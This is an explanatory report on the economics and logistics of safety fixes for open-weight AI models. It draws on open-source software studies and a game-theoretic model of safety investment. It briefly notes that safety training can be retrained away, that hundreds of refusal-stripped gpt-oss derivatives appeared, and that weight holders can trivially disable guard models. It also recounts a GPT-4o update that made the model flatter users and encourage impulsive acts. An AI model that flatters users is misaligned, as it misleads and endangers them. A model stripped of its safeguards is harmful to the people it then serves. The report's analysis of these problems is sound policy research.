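# Who contributes safety fixes to openly released AI models, and the incentives behind it

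## What a safety fix to an open-weight model is, and who can make one

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds to users. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without asking its maker, train it further and share the result. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight models. Closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, stay on their maker's servers, and customers use them over the internet.

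An open-weight release can include less than an open-source one. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) uses a definition under which a developer must make the weights widely available but may keep the training data and code private and attach conditions on use. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many releases that companies call "open" leave out the training data and code. Outsiders can therefore alter the finished model but usually cannot rebuild it from the start, which limits the fixes they can make.

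Many copies of open-weight models exist. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier.

### From release to product

A model released in April 2024 went through most of the steps between an original developer and an end user. The original developer, the French company Mistral AI, trained Mixtral 8x22B and released its weights. Microsoft researchers trained that model further to make a derivative, WizardLM-2, which they published on the model hub Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. The model host was OctoAI, a company that ran open models on its own servers and sold access to them. OctoAI recounts in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* that it put the model online almost at once. A firm that built the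 hosted model into a product such as a customer-service assistant would be the deploying company, and the person typing questions into the assistant would be the end user, who may not know which model is answering.

Real chains are often messier. A deploying company can skip the host and run the weights itself, and some organisations hold several positions at once (Hugging Face both distributes models and runs them). Models can also be modified repeatedly. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that 7% of downloads on Hugging Face go to models that have been modified two or more times. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that the stages of a chain often lie in different jurisdictions, and that long chains make it harder to determine who is accountable when something goes wrong.

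### Where a fix can sit

A safety fix here means any change or added tool that lowers the chance or severity of harm from a model. It can be applied in six places, and both who can make it and who can do without it vary from place to place.

| Where the fix sits | Who can make it | Who can leave it out or undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The original developer, before training | Nobody can skip it, but anyone who trains the model further can put the missing material back |
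| Weights | The original developer, or anyone who makes a derivative | Anyone who keeps an older copy or trains the safeguard away |
| Guard model (a separate classifier that checks what goes in or comes out) | Any organisation able to train a classifier | Whoever runs the system |
| Hosting service | The model host | Any customer who downloads the weights and runs them elsewhere |
| File format and tools | Model hubs and the programmers who write loading and running software | Anyone who stays with the older format or tool |
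| Documentation | The original developer, makers of derivatives, model hubs | Every reader, and every derivative maker who does not copy it |

The original developer is almost the only one who can fix a model's training data. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a filter that removed harmful material, especially hazardous biological knowledge, before training. Training the larger model then took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. If the filter missed something, correcting the data would mean repeating much of that training, and no company deploying the model is going to pay for that on the developer's behalf.

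Changing the weights of a finished model is far cheaper. Many groups can afford to train one on a few thousand extra examples, and some do this to make it refuse more requests, while others do it to remove refusals altogether. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals deliberately removed appeared after its release. Training a model for a harmless purpose may also weaken its built-in safeguards without anyone noticing. How much tampering these safeguards can withstand has to be tested by experiment.

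A company can add a guard model without changing the weights of the model it deploys. Because those weights are unchanged, disabling the guard is, as Casper and colleagues put it, trivial for anyone who holds them. A guard model is therefore useful to a company that wants a safe product, but it can't stop someone with the weights who wants a harmful model.

Hosts are better placed than most to act on misuse, because requests pass through their servers. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, a report by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, notes that a host can monitor how customers use a model and enforce its terms, while nobody can do this for a copy on a private machine. A hub that only distributes files can do less. It can remove a model or make it harder to find, but its sanctions apply to user accounts, so they reach people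 who upload more reliably than people who download.

Some older model file formats can carry program code that runs when a user opens the file. A format that stores only numbers prevents this. The software that runs a model can also affect its safety. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system messages above developer messages, and developer messages above user messages. Special markup identifies each type of message, so a company that deploys the model with the wrong markup would presumably lose some of the ranking's protection.

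Documentation seems the easiest place to make a safety fix because a warning takes little effort to write, but the warning may not carry over to derivative models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, traced families of derivatives and found that their descriptive pages grow shorter in later generations and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. The original developer's warning may well be missing two generations later.

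The title of OpenAI's gpt-oss document reflects this division of labour. The company called it a "model card" rather than a "system card" because, it said, other people would build systems around the model and decide how to keep them safe. It wrote that some deploying companies would have to add safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own products. People in the field tend to expect more of the original developer. Participants in an April 2024 workshop held by Partnership on AI and GitHub worked through fifteen protective measures. In the list that Srikumar and colleagues drew up from the workshop, the original developer has a leading role in twelve measures, and organisations that adapt models have a leading role in one.

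### Why this differs from patching software

In open-source software, a programmer who finds a fault changes a few lines and submits them to the project's maintainers. The maintainers read the change, run automatic tests and merge it into the main version, and users then install the update. In *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*, Colin Raffel gives the example of the programming language Python, which has taken in thousands of corrections this way over several decades. He complained that pretrained models are never updated and that people use them as they are until a better one comes along.

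This is partly because models are trained by gradient descent, a procedure that typically adjusts all the weights slightly at each of many steps. A fix for one bad behaviour can therefore change billions of numbers, and no reader could find the equivalent of the line of code that fixed it. If two teams start from the same model, and one stops it giving dangerous medical advice while the other stops it leaking private data, nobody can compare the two results and keep both edits. The usual substitute is to average the changes, which can degrade the model when the teams trained on different sorts of data. Testing is also harder, because a software test has a right answer, whereas the maintainer of a model has to decide whether its behaviour is acceptable over dozens of tasks.

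Researchers have tried to narrow this gap. *Git-Theta* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2023) extended Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, to handle weights. A more recent proposal, *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), leaves the weights unchanged and adds a short prefix, a string of numbers placed ahead of the user's text. The vendor needs a second, safer model to copy from. Using a set of training prompts, it trains the prefix to move the old model's probabilities for the next word-piece towards the safer model's. Customers receive only the prefix, so the update is small and the vendor can send it out between major releases. Customers still have to attach it, and the scheme assumes that the vendor is in touch with them.

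Delivering a safety fix is the harder problem. Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) that once weights are public, there is no way to roll back every existing copy or ensure that every copy receives safety updates. Seger and colleagues argue in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that the lessons of open-source software should not be carried over to these models, partly because nothing stops people from continuing to use a released model that has a flaw. Many people run outdated software too, but a software project at least has a main version to repair and users who are in the habit of installing updates, while a released model normally has neither.

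The developer also doesn't know whom to warn. Download counts are the best public measure of use, but Lambert and Brand explain that they track it only loosely. A company that downloads a model once and copies it across its own servers counts as a single download, while automated testing systems that repeatedly download the same file inflate the total.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference by comparing two OpenAI models. One is GPT-4o, the closed model then used in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company saw by Sunday that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours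 and required no action from users. Casper and colleagues credit outside evaluators with finding the fault, while OpenAI's account mentions its own monitoring and user feedback.

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August of the same year. By 23 May 2026 people had downloaded the smaller version 68.3 million times and the larger one 37.8 million times. If gpt-oss had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have deleted the files from Hugging Face and published a better version, but every copy already downloaded would have behaved as before. OpenAI knew this when it released the model, and warned in the model card that attackers could retrain gpt-oss and that it would then have no way to add protections or revoke access. The developer of a closed model can still change its filters, cut off a customer, watch for patterns of misuse or shut the system down, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy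 for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

The gpt-oss half of that comparison is hypothetical, since OpenAI never tried to recall the model. Microsoft did try to recall WizardLM-2, taking it down a few hours after release because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output. 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* that several people had already downloaded the model and that copies spread online. OctoAI was already serving it to customers. In April 2026, two years later, the host DeepInfra still listed the smaller WizardLM-2-7B under Microsoft's logo.

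### Making a fix, using it and contributing it back

Discussions of open-model safety often conflate three acts that need separate explanations. Making a fix means producing the changed weights, filter or test. Using it means running it in a system that people rely on. Contributing it back means publishing it so that the original developer and other users can adopt it.

An organization can make, publish or use a safety fix without doing all three. A hospital that runs a Llama derivative may build and use a filter against wrong drug doses, but if it keeps the filter in-house, no other hospital is safer. A university group may publish a method for hardening weights that no product ever adopts. A start-up can use somebody else's guard model without making or publishing a fix itself.

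Contributing a fix back also achieves less with an open-weight model than with software, because there is no main version to merge it into. A company that deploys the model can publish its modified version, its training examples or its filter, or it can report the fault and hope that the developer deals with it in the next model. Copies already in use stay as they were unless their owners seek out the fix. A contributor is therefore less certain that the work will reach anyone, and the developer has less to offer in return.

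Three ideas from economics help explain who does the work anyway. One is the complement, a good or service that is worth more when another is cheap and widely used. Hosting and chips are complements to free models, so a company that sells either may profit from paying for improvements that it gives away.

Selective disclosure means publishing some of one's improvements and withholding others for commercial reasons. In his studies of open-source software, Joachim Henkel called this "selective revealing".

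Free riding is using a shared good without contributing to it, which leaves the good undersupplied. If every company that deploys a model waits for another to publish a decent filter, each is acting sensibly, but the filter may never appear.

Casper and colleagues suspect that something like this is already happening. They describe the science of managing open-model risks as a collective good, and they judge that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for the most capable open models. This is the opinion of researchers in the field and needs checking against the record. Do the original developers make open-weight models safer after release, or do the companies that deploy them, the hosts, or nonprofits and academics? Which of them publish their fixes, and what do they gain from it? Research on open-source software gives reasons to expect a good deal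 of sharing, but it is based on code that maintainers can merge and users can update. The evidence needs to show how far its predictions hold for AI models, and which safety work nobody has sufficient reason to do.

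## What studies of open-source software found about why firms contribute and what they withhold

Companies were improving free software and giving the improvements away long before anyone released a language model, and researchers have asked them why. They have most closely measured embedded Linux, the versions of the Linux operating system that run inside devices such as internet routers, handheld computers and machine controls. A firm that makes one of these devices adapts a free, general-purpose system and sells the result as part of a product. A company that deploys an open-weight model does much the same, so the device makers' habits are a reasonable basis for a first guess about what deploying companies will do with their safety fixes.

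### How much code the firms published

Linux is licensed under the GNU General Public License (GPL). Anyone who distributes a modified version must give recipients its source code, the text programmers read and write, and let them change and redistribute it. An economist would expect firms to write too little code on those terms, since competitors can use it without paying.

Joachim Henkel, who studied innovation at the University of Munich, and his student Mark Tins surveyed embedded Linux developers online from November 2003 to March 2004 (Henkel and Tins 2004, *Munich/MIT Survey*). They advertised the questionnaire on websites and mailing lists for these developers and received 268 valid responses from 39 countries. About half of the respondents worked for makers of devices or components, and 22% worked for software companies that specialised in embedded Linux. The rest were hobbyists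 or worked at universities or other non-profit research organisations.

Respondents estimated what share of their organisation's code it made public. They counted only code that other people could use, because much of the code in a device is useless to anyone but its maker.

| Respondents | Mean share published | Median share | Number who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software companies specialising in embedded Linux | 57.5% | 60% | 39 |
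| Makers of devices and components | 45.5% | 31.5% | 86 |
| Universities and hobbyists | 92% | 100% | 51 |

Across all the companies, the average share published was 49%. Henkel and Tins considered this high, given that most device makers came from a culture of publishing nothing. But answers ranged from 1% to 100%, and half of the hardware makers published less than about a third.

The true figure was probably lower than 49%. People who answer a questionnaire from an open-source mailing list are probably keener on sharing than their colleagues, and 72 of the 197 company respondents gave no figure. The lowest answer was 1%, so firms that published nothing may be missing too.

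Firms seemed to be publishing more over time. Of 142 company respondents, 49% thought their firm published more than it had in 2000, 41% saw no change and 10% thought it published less. Firms that had worked with embedded Linux for longer also published a larger share. Henkel and Tins's explanation is that companies used to secrecy need time to become comfortable with open source.

### What they kept back, and for how long

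The GPL allows firms more secrecy than its reputation suggests. It requires them to give source code only to those who receive the program. A software firm can deliver its version of Linux to one paying customer, who usually has no reason to pass it on. Once that customer's device goes on sale, its buyers can ask for the code. Henkel (2003), in *Software Development in Embedded Linux*, put the delay at about a year. He had conducted twenty interviews between June and December 2002, eleven of them with embedded Linux firms.

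Firms could also withhold the source code of drivers, the software that lets an operating system work with a particular component, such as a graphics chip. They could supply a driver in compiled form, which a machine can run but a programmer can't easily read. Some developers disputed the practice, but the industry generally accepted it. Henkel (2004), in *Patterns of Free Revealing*, concluded from the survey that firms routinely protected their work while still complying with the GPL.

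Firms mostly protected the code that made their product better than a competitor's. Henkel's interviewees kept such code in-house and handed it over as late as they could. They shared generic code more freely, and programmers who fixed a bug in the standard version usually sent in the fix. MontaVista, an American vendor of embedded Linux, wrote a patch that lets Linux interrupt one task for a more urgent one. It promoted the patch to other developers until Linus Torvalds, Linux's creator, accepted it into the standard version.

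Generic and distinctive code overlapped in practice. Among survey respondents at software companies, 71% agreed that the code their firm typically published was generic enough for many others to use, but 47% agreed it helped set their product apart. Among hardware makers, 53% called the published code generic, and 53% called it specific to their own hardware. Code written for one company's chip is presumably safe to publish, because a competitor without the chip can do little with it.

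Companies that held code back feared that competitors would use it or learn from it. Some had written software to order for customers who wanted to keep it private, and others didn't want the work of supporting what they published. One respondent said his company had built up an image of superior products and that showing the code would ruin that image. When Henkel and Tins asked what hindered public embedded Linux projects, 45% of respondents pointed to companies that were too restrictive with their code, making this the second most common answer after poor documentation.

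The interviews and the survey found opposite trends in how much code firms published. In 2000, at the height of investors' enthusiasm for Linux, specialist vendors gave away full versions of their systems. By late 2002 few still did, and most earned part of their profit from software they did not give away. Henkel blamed a weak economy and, in some cases, pressure from venture capitalists. A year later the survey found that publication was rising. One possible explanation is that hardware makers dominated the survey. Vendors whose main product is code have to withhold more of it when money is short, but hardware makers can publish more because they earn their income from devices.

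### Why they published at all

The most common reason hardware makers gave for publishing code was that the GPL required it (65% agreed). Next, 60% agreed that other developers fixed bugs and published the fixes, and 59% agreed that their own maintenance became easier once the standard version included their code. The same share wanted to look like good members of the open-source community, which is partly a way of getting help from other developers. Software companies cared more about their technical reputation than hardware makers did (60% against 45%).

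Henkel found that embedded Linux firms built each new release from the newest standard Linux, not from their own previous release. If standard Linux had absorbed a firm's change, the new release already included it, and other people helped maintain it. If the firm had kept the change private, it had to add it again and check it against everything that had changed in the meantime. Publishing could therefore save a firm money even if no competitor ever shared anything in return.

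Some competitors did return code to shared projects. MontaVista had six people on the project that adapted Linux to PowerPC processors, working alongside programmers from rival vendors such as Lineo, Red Hat and FSMLabs. By an unwritten rule, participants kept to technical matters and did not advertise their companies.

Competing firms could cooperate on open-source software because they needed different features. *The Jukebox Mode of Innovation* (Henkel, 2006) compares them to people in a bar who each pay for a song that nobody else is likely to choose, and who all hear the whole evening's music. A firm that needs an unusual feature can't wait for somebody else to write it, so it writes the feature itself. Publishing the code then does the firm little harm, because few competitors need exactly that feature. Henkel also built a formal model of this idea with two competing firms.

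Personal conviction mattered as well. Among programmers at hardware makers, 93% agreed that it was fair to give something back to the community. They often had a say in what the company published, and when Henkel and Tins listed possible company policies, hardware respondents most often chose the statement that there was no official policy (24%). In *Champions of revealing*, Henkel (2009) found no sign in interviews or survey data that programmers' belief in free software led them to publish code in ways that harmed their company.

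### Component makers and their customers

*Selective revealing in open innovation processes* (2006) describes the surveyed firms as contributing code voluntarily. Henkel, Schöberl and Alexy are more cautious in *The emergence of openness* (2014). They point out that most of those firms were modifying code under the GPL, so the firms had to disclose it eventually and could choose only when.

For their own study, the researchers chose firms that were free to decide whether to release their code. These firms make processors, single-board computers and data acquisition cards (which feed measurements into a computer), and they also write the Linux drivers for these components. The industry does not normally treat such drivers as modified versions of Linux, so a company can keep the source code secret for good, as most had traditionally done.

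In 2005 and 2006, the researchers interviewed people at eight component makers and at eight device makers, which buy the components. They then tried to reach every company they could identify in the three product groups, sending a questionnaire to 192 of them. They received 74 answers, of which 67 were usable. For 64 of the respondents, they also had product catalogues or other documents showing whether the firm published drivers, and these always matched the answers. That makes the figures more dependable than those from the open online survey.

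Of the 67 firms, 21 published none of their driver code, 22 published some and 24 published all of it. On average, firms published 57% of their driver code, but only 22% of their driver code went to a public open-source project, where other programmers could work on it with the company. Some firms just put files on their website and did not intend to discuss them with anyone, a practice open-source developers called "code without community".

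Customers were the first to push component makers to release driver code. With drivers for Windows and other proprietary systems, the makers had told customers that they couldn't show the code because the system's owner had rights in it. Customers accepted this, although the makers could sometimes have obtained permission. That excuse mostly didn't apply to Linux, and customers began to ask for the code so that they could fix bugs themselves, adapt the drivers and depend less on their suppliers. A manager at an American component maker predicted that if his firm stopped providing the code, customers "would be on the phone in five minutes".

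Once a firm had given in, it often found publishing useful. Outsiders tested the drivers, corrected them and adapted them to new versions of Linux. Among firms that published more in 2006 than in 2000, 68% agreed that they had gone through a learning process, and 59% cited good experiences with customer satisfaction. The 35 firms that already supplied Linux drivers in 2000 raised the share they published from 52% that year to 61% in 2006.

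The statistical analysis supports part of this account. Firms that felt more pressure from customers were more likely to publish something, but pressure did not predict how much they published or whether they contributed to a public project. The amount depended more on how long a firm had been publishing and how highly it rated technical help from outside. Firms that had worked with embedded Linux since they were founded gave 46% of their driver code to public projects, while the others gave 17%. With 67 firms and a single year of data, the analysis can't establish that customer pressure came before openness, and the interviews are better evidence for that.

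Posting a safety fix as a file on a website is very different from contributing a fix that other people can maintain. Customers seem able to get a company to post the file, but getting it to work with outsiders takes longer and may depend on how the company was originally set up.

Some firms had good reason to keep refusing to publish their drivers. If a component is much like its competitors and its main advantage is in the driver, publishing the driver gives that advantage away. A firm whose technology is ordinary throughout has less to lose, and can even use openness to compete with a stronger rival. Intel tried this in graphics by offering open drivers against the faster chips of ATI and NVIDIA.

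### Giving away software to sell something else

Large technology companies contributed to Linux because they sold products and services that complemented it. IBM announced in 2001 that it would invest over a billion dollars in Linux, and it sold consulting and proprietary software to its users. HP also contributed and sold computers to run it, while Red Hat sold training and support. In 2009, Carlo Daffara studied 218 companies that earned at least a quarter of their revenue from open source, directly or indirectly, and found that selling services around the software was one of their two main kinds of business strategy.

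Lerner and Tirole, in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, argued that ordinary economics could explain much of this behaviour. They used the theory of how firms compete to explain why companies contribute. A company gains if the extra profit on what it sells exceeds the cost of the work plus anything it could have earned by charging for the software. They explained individual programmers' contributions by "career concerns", the wish to impress future employers. Consistent with this, 56% of contributors in a later survey thought that their open-source work had been important in getting their current job, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open Source Jobs Remain Secure During COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020).

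Sales of complementary products explain less about why firms contribute to embedded Linux. Henkel largely ruled out this motive because the code is built into hardware makers' devices and is the main product of specialist software vendors. These firms gave code away mainly because they got code back.

These are two separate reasons to contribute, and they apply to different companies that work with open-weight models. A chip maker or a model host can profit from a better free model even if nobody sends it improvements. A company that builds the model into its own product is more like the device makers, and it needs something in return. If sharing a fix brings it no bug reports, improved versions or savings on maintenance, it lacks the main reason device makers gave for sharing.

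Much of the software around AI models developed in the same way as other open-source software. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, credit open libraries such as PyTorch, a toolkit for building and training models, and Hugging Face's Transformers with making advanced methods widely accessible. They also note that open test suites, including one from the research group EleutherAI, have become de facto industry standards. These are all ordinary code, and a competent programmer can usually contribute to open-source software with an ordinary computer. Tan and colleagues argue that large models differ because contributing meaningfully to their development requires money, computing power and data that most potential contributors lack. They are advocating public investment in AI, but the difference in required resources is not in dispute.

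### Who pays for security

Firms can justify paying for features and drivers because these help sell products, and for bug fixes because they keep products working. Paying to look for undiscovered flaws is harder to justify, particularly when competitors use the same software and would benefit just as much.

The best-known example is OpenSSL, a free software library that encrypts connections to a large share of the world's websites. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in released versions of OpenSSL for two years. The software did not check the stated length of one kind of message, so attackers could read pieces of a server's memory, which might contain passwords or encryption keys. Some of the world's richest companies depended on OpenSSL, yet the project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations.

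Any of those companies could easily have afforded a proper review. Within weeks of the disclosure, the Linux Foundation, an industry body that supports Linux and other open-source projects, set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative. About a dozen companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook, each pledged $100,000 a year for three years. OpenSSL was among the first projects to receive funding.

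The joint effort outlasted the emergency. In February 2020 the Linux Foundation (2020) announced a preliminary census of the most widely used open-source software, which the initiative had carried out with Harvard's Laboratory for Innovation Science as a step towards securing it. The same partners surveyed the people who write such software. The Linux Foundation's *Report on the 2020 FOSS Contributor Survey* (2020) places this work within a newer body, the Open Source Security Foundation. ("FOSS" stands for free and open-source software.)

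The survey drew 1,866 responses, according to AIwire's *Open Source Survey Reviews Project Security and Sustainability Issues* (2020), and the published results cover just under 1,200 contributors. BetaNews' *Open source developers spend less than three percent of their time* reported that they spent an average of 2.27% of their time on security and had little desire to spend more. Their main motives for contributing were to add a feature or fix they needed, to learn, and to do creative or enjoyable work. Looking for other people's mistakes in old code does little to satisfy these motives. It probably also does less for a career, since a future employer can see a new feature but not an attack that was prevented.

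Employers paid 52% of the respondents specifically to develop open-source software, so volunteers alone don't explain the lack of security work. Those employers evidently didn't ask for much of it.

Respondents estimated the 2.27% figure themselves, and it may understate the work done on security, since ordinary bug fixing also removes security flaws and specialists elsewhere may do some of the work. A small share of time could also be enough. But the survey came six years after Heartbleed, and the contributors' answers suggest that the new money had paid for particular projects without changing how most programmers spent their time.

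### Four predictions for open-weight models

These findings suggest four predictions about who will publish safety fixes for AI models. The firms in the studies worked under a licence that required some disclosure, could merge changes with little effort, and shared the upkeep of one main version. Most open-weight models have none of these conditions, so each prediction could be wrong.

Firms publish fixes that raise demand for something they sell. A company that hosts models should be willing to pay for a free safety filter if it would lead nervous customers to rent more computing time, and a chip maker should have the same incentive. Customers of companies that deploy models might also demand safer ones, as device makers demanded open drivers.

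A device maker could tell at once whether it had received a driver's source code, but a company that buys access to a model can't tell how safe it is without testing it. A supplier can therefore advertise safety without providing much. Some fixes may also reduce demand, because a model that refuses more dangerous requests tends to refuse a few harmless ones too, and customers notice those refusals first. When a fix makes the product less convenient, the commercial motive that led firms to publish driver code could discourage suppliers from publishing the fix.

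Firms withhold fixes that set their product apart. If a company's medical assistant makes fewer dangerous mistakes than its competitors' assistants, that is a selling point, so the company will probably treat the training data and filters that prevent those mistakes as trade secrets.

The embedded Linux firms could keep most of their secrets for only about a year, because the GPL eventually gave buyers a right to the code. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, and neither licence requires anyone to publish a modified version. Even a licence like the GPL would not reach many uses of these models, because a company that runs a model on its own servers and sells only the answers never distributes the weights. European law will require makers of digital products to share certain vulnerability fixes, but not to publish improvements in general.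 Firms may therefore withhold more of their improvements to open models than they did with Linux, and withhold them permanently. Tan and colleagues already describe the later stages of training as often closed, with data from users' interactions kept within separate platforms.

This prediction may be too gloomy. If companies decide that one competitor's scandal hurts them all, they may stop treating safety as a way to win customers. They would then have less reason for secrecy, although some might still keep a filter private so that attackers can't study it.

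**3. Firms tend to publish general fixes and keep those tailored to their own use.** For example, a safer file format should become public sooner than a filter a bank built around its own complaints procedure. This is at most a tendency, because studies of embedded Linux found that hardware makers published plenty of code specific to their own devices.

Firms have much less reason to publish fixes to model weights, even general ones. When a firm got its change into standard Linux, the next version included it. A developer's new model doesn't include the fixes other firms made to the old model's weights. A firm that retrained the old model to remove a fault therefore has to test the new one for it and perhaps repeat the training, whether or not it published the first fix. It could publish its training examples in the hope that the developer uses them, but these may contain customers' conversations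 or material with unclear copyright. Tan and colleagues regard such legal uncertainty as a serious obstacle to sharing data.

The prediction is more likely to hold where the fix is itself software, because loading tools and test suites have maintainers who can accept a change and other users who can help maintain it. If the findings of the software studies apply here, companies should contribute more to the tools around a model than to the model itself.

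**4. Upkeep that benefits everyone but brings in no revenue stays underfunded until an incident, and is then paid for jointly.** Testing widely used open-weight models for new kinds of misuse and maintaining old models that many products still run on both seem to be this kind of work. Tan and colleagues warn that safety work needs sustained investment, which volunteer communities and underfunded organisations cannot reliably provide.

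The first half of the prediction seems likely to hold, but the second half is much less certain. Heartbleed was one identifiable flaw in one library. Its maintainers could correct it, website owners could install the correction, and companies that wanted to help knew where to send money. An open-weight model may have no maintainers once its developer has moved on to the next one, and paying the developer to repair the old model could mean subsidising a competitor. It may also be hard to trace an incident to a particular model. Someone who misuses a copy on a private machine leaves no record with the developer or a host, so the harm might never cause the shared alarm that led companies to donate in 2014. But AI companies have already formed alliances to support common safety tools, so some of the money may come without a similar crisis.

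## What economic models predict about who pays for safety

Henkel and his colleagues asked firms what they had done with their code. Economists can also model firms' decisions by writing down what each party earns and pays, then working out what it would do if it cared only about profit. Several recent papers do this for the chain from an AI developer to the companies that use its model. They offer no evidence of how real firms behave, but they show which assumptions lead to which results.

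### A provider and its competing customers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers one provider that has developed a language model and several competing firms that pay to deploy it. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies that use the model in a customer-service chatbot. The chatbot lowers their costs, but it might give unqualified legal advice to a customer who asks about cancelling a booking, which would damage the agency's reputation. The provider can reduce this risk by training the model on more safety data. An agency can also train its own version further on its own business data.

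The game has four stages:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to pay for.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and they compete for customers.

Tsoy solves the game from the last stage backwards, since each party anticipates what the others will do later. Only the firms bear the cost of accidents, through lost reputation or penalties. The provider has an indirect interest in safety, because firms will pay more for a safer model.

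A firm's level of safety is $k + n^{\rho}$, where $k$ is the amount of safety data the firm adds and $n$ is the amount the provider has used, with the model's starting level of safety counted as 1. The exponent $\rho$, between 0 and 1, describes how well the provider's general data transfers to the firm's task. If $\rho$ is 1/2, 25 units of the provider's data contribute as much to the firm's safety as 5 units of the firm's own.

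Accidents add $b/(k+n^{\rho})^{\beta}$ to the cost of each unit the firm sells. The number $b$ is the accident cost when nobody has done any extra training, and $\beta$ describes how quickly that cost falls as data accumulates. A firm keeps adding data until another unit would cost more than it saves:

$$k^* = \max(0,\; k_m - n^{\rho}), \qquad k_m = \left(\frac{\beta b A}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

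The price of a unit of the firm's data is $\lambda$, and $A$ is the profit the firm loses when its cost per unit sold rises by one. The firm therefore has a target level of safety, $k_m$. If the provider falls short of that target, the firm makes up the difference, and otherwise it adds nothing.

The provider's choice is

$$n^* = \max(1,\; \min(n_b, n_s))$$

and, when firms pay a flat subscription,

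$$n_s = \left(\frac{m\phi\rho\lambda}{\lambda_p}\right)^{1/(1-\rho)}, \qquad n_b = \left(\frac{m\phi\rho\beta bA}{\lambda_p}\right)^{1/(1+\rho\beta)}$$

There are $m$ firms, and a unit of data costs the provider $\lambda_p$. The provider's bargaining power, $\phi$, is the share it receives of each firm's gain from using the model, from 0 to 1. The formula for $n_s$ applies while the firms are still adding their own data, when the provider's work saves them training costs. Once the firms have stopped, further work by the provider reduces accidents directly, and $n_b$ applies. The provider chooses the smaller of the two amounts, but never less than the starting level of 1.

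### Ten firms doing the same work

As an illustration, suppose that ten firms pay subscriptions, $\rho = 1/2$, $\beta = 1$, $bA = 100$, and a unit of data costs everyone 1. Each firm's target is then $\sqrt{100} = 10$.

| Case | Provider's level, $n$ | Provider spends | Each firm adds | Total spending | Safety of each firm's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider has no bargaining power ($\phi = 0$) | 1 | 0 | 9 | 90 | 10 |
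| Provider has half the bargaining power ($\phi = 0.5$) | 6.25 | 5.25 | 7.5 | 80.25 | 10 |
| Coordinated optimum for the provider | 25 | 24 | 5 | 74 | 10 |

Every row ends with the same level of safety, but the rows differ in how much the ten firms spend on training that the provider could have done once for all of them.

The provider does too little of this work because it receives only part of the gain through its fee. At a given $n$, the ten firms together save $10\sqrt{n}$ on their own training. A provider with half the bargaining power receives half of that saving, so it maximises $5\sqrt{n} - n$ and chooses $n = 6.25$. If it received the whole saving, it would maximise $10\sqrt{n} - n$ and choose $n = 25$. The firms would gain by jointly paying for the extra work, but each bargains separately, and only after the provider has invested. Tsoy describes this as a collective-action problem.

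Charging by the token (a word or piece of a word) makes the shortfall worse, because each use adds to the firms' costs. If the firms' products are moderately good substitutes for one another, a provider with half the bargaining power invests about 4.1 under token pricing, compared with 6.25 under subscriptions.

The first row is the closest in the table to a free release of weights, but that reading is an inference. A provider with no bargaining power still sells access, at a price that just covers the cost of running the model. Tsoy's appendix on open-weight models supports the comparison. In it, firms get a free model at the starting level of safety, and their final level is the larger of $k_m$ and 1, as in the first row.

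According to the appendix, safety is generally lower with an open-weight model than with a paid provider. The table doesn't show this because ten firms are too few for the difference to appear. A provider's work benefits every customer, so it invests more as it gains customers. If $bA$ stays at 100, a provider with half the bargaining power reaches the firms' target on its own once it has 40 of them, and total spending is 99. Forty firms using a free model would spend 360 to become equally safe. With 80 firms, the paid provider exceeds the target, reaching 12.6, while users of the free model remain at 10. The real gap would be somewhat different, since $A$ falls as more firms share a market.

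Some of the work the firms repeat is worth paying for. In the ten-firm case, a provider acting alone would need 100 units of data to reach a safety level of 10. This would cost 99, compared with 90 if the firms did everything themselves. General data is a poor substitute for a travel agency's own records, so the cheapest arrangement combines the two.

All of this depends on firms paying for their accidents. If a firm's $bA$ is only 1, its target is also 1, which the untouched model already meets, so the firm adds nothing. A company that could start again under a new brand name after a scandal might be in this position. If it uses a free model whose developer has no fee income to lose, its customers get only the starting level of safety.

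A free alternative does not necessarily make a paid provider invest less in safety. According to Tsoy's appendix, firms that can fall back on an open-weight model negotiate a lower fee from the provider, but the provider's best level of safety investment stays the same. The provider must still earn enough to stay in business.

### What it costs to help a rival

In Tsoy's game a firm's own training benefits only that firm, and nobody has the option of sharing. The formula that Tsoy uses for competition nevertheless shows what sharing would cost. Each firm sells

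$$q_i = \frac{2-\gamma-(2+\gamma(m-2))\,c_i+\gamma\sum_{j\neq i}c_j}{(2-\gamma)(2+\gamma(m-1))}$$

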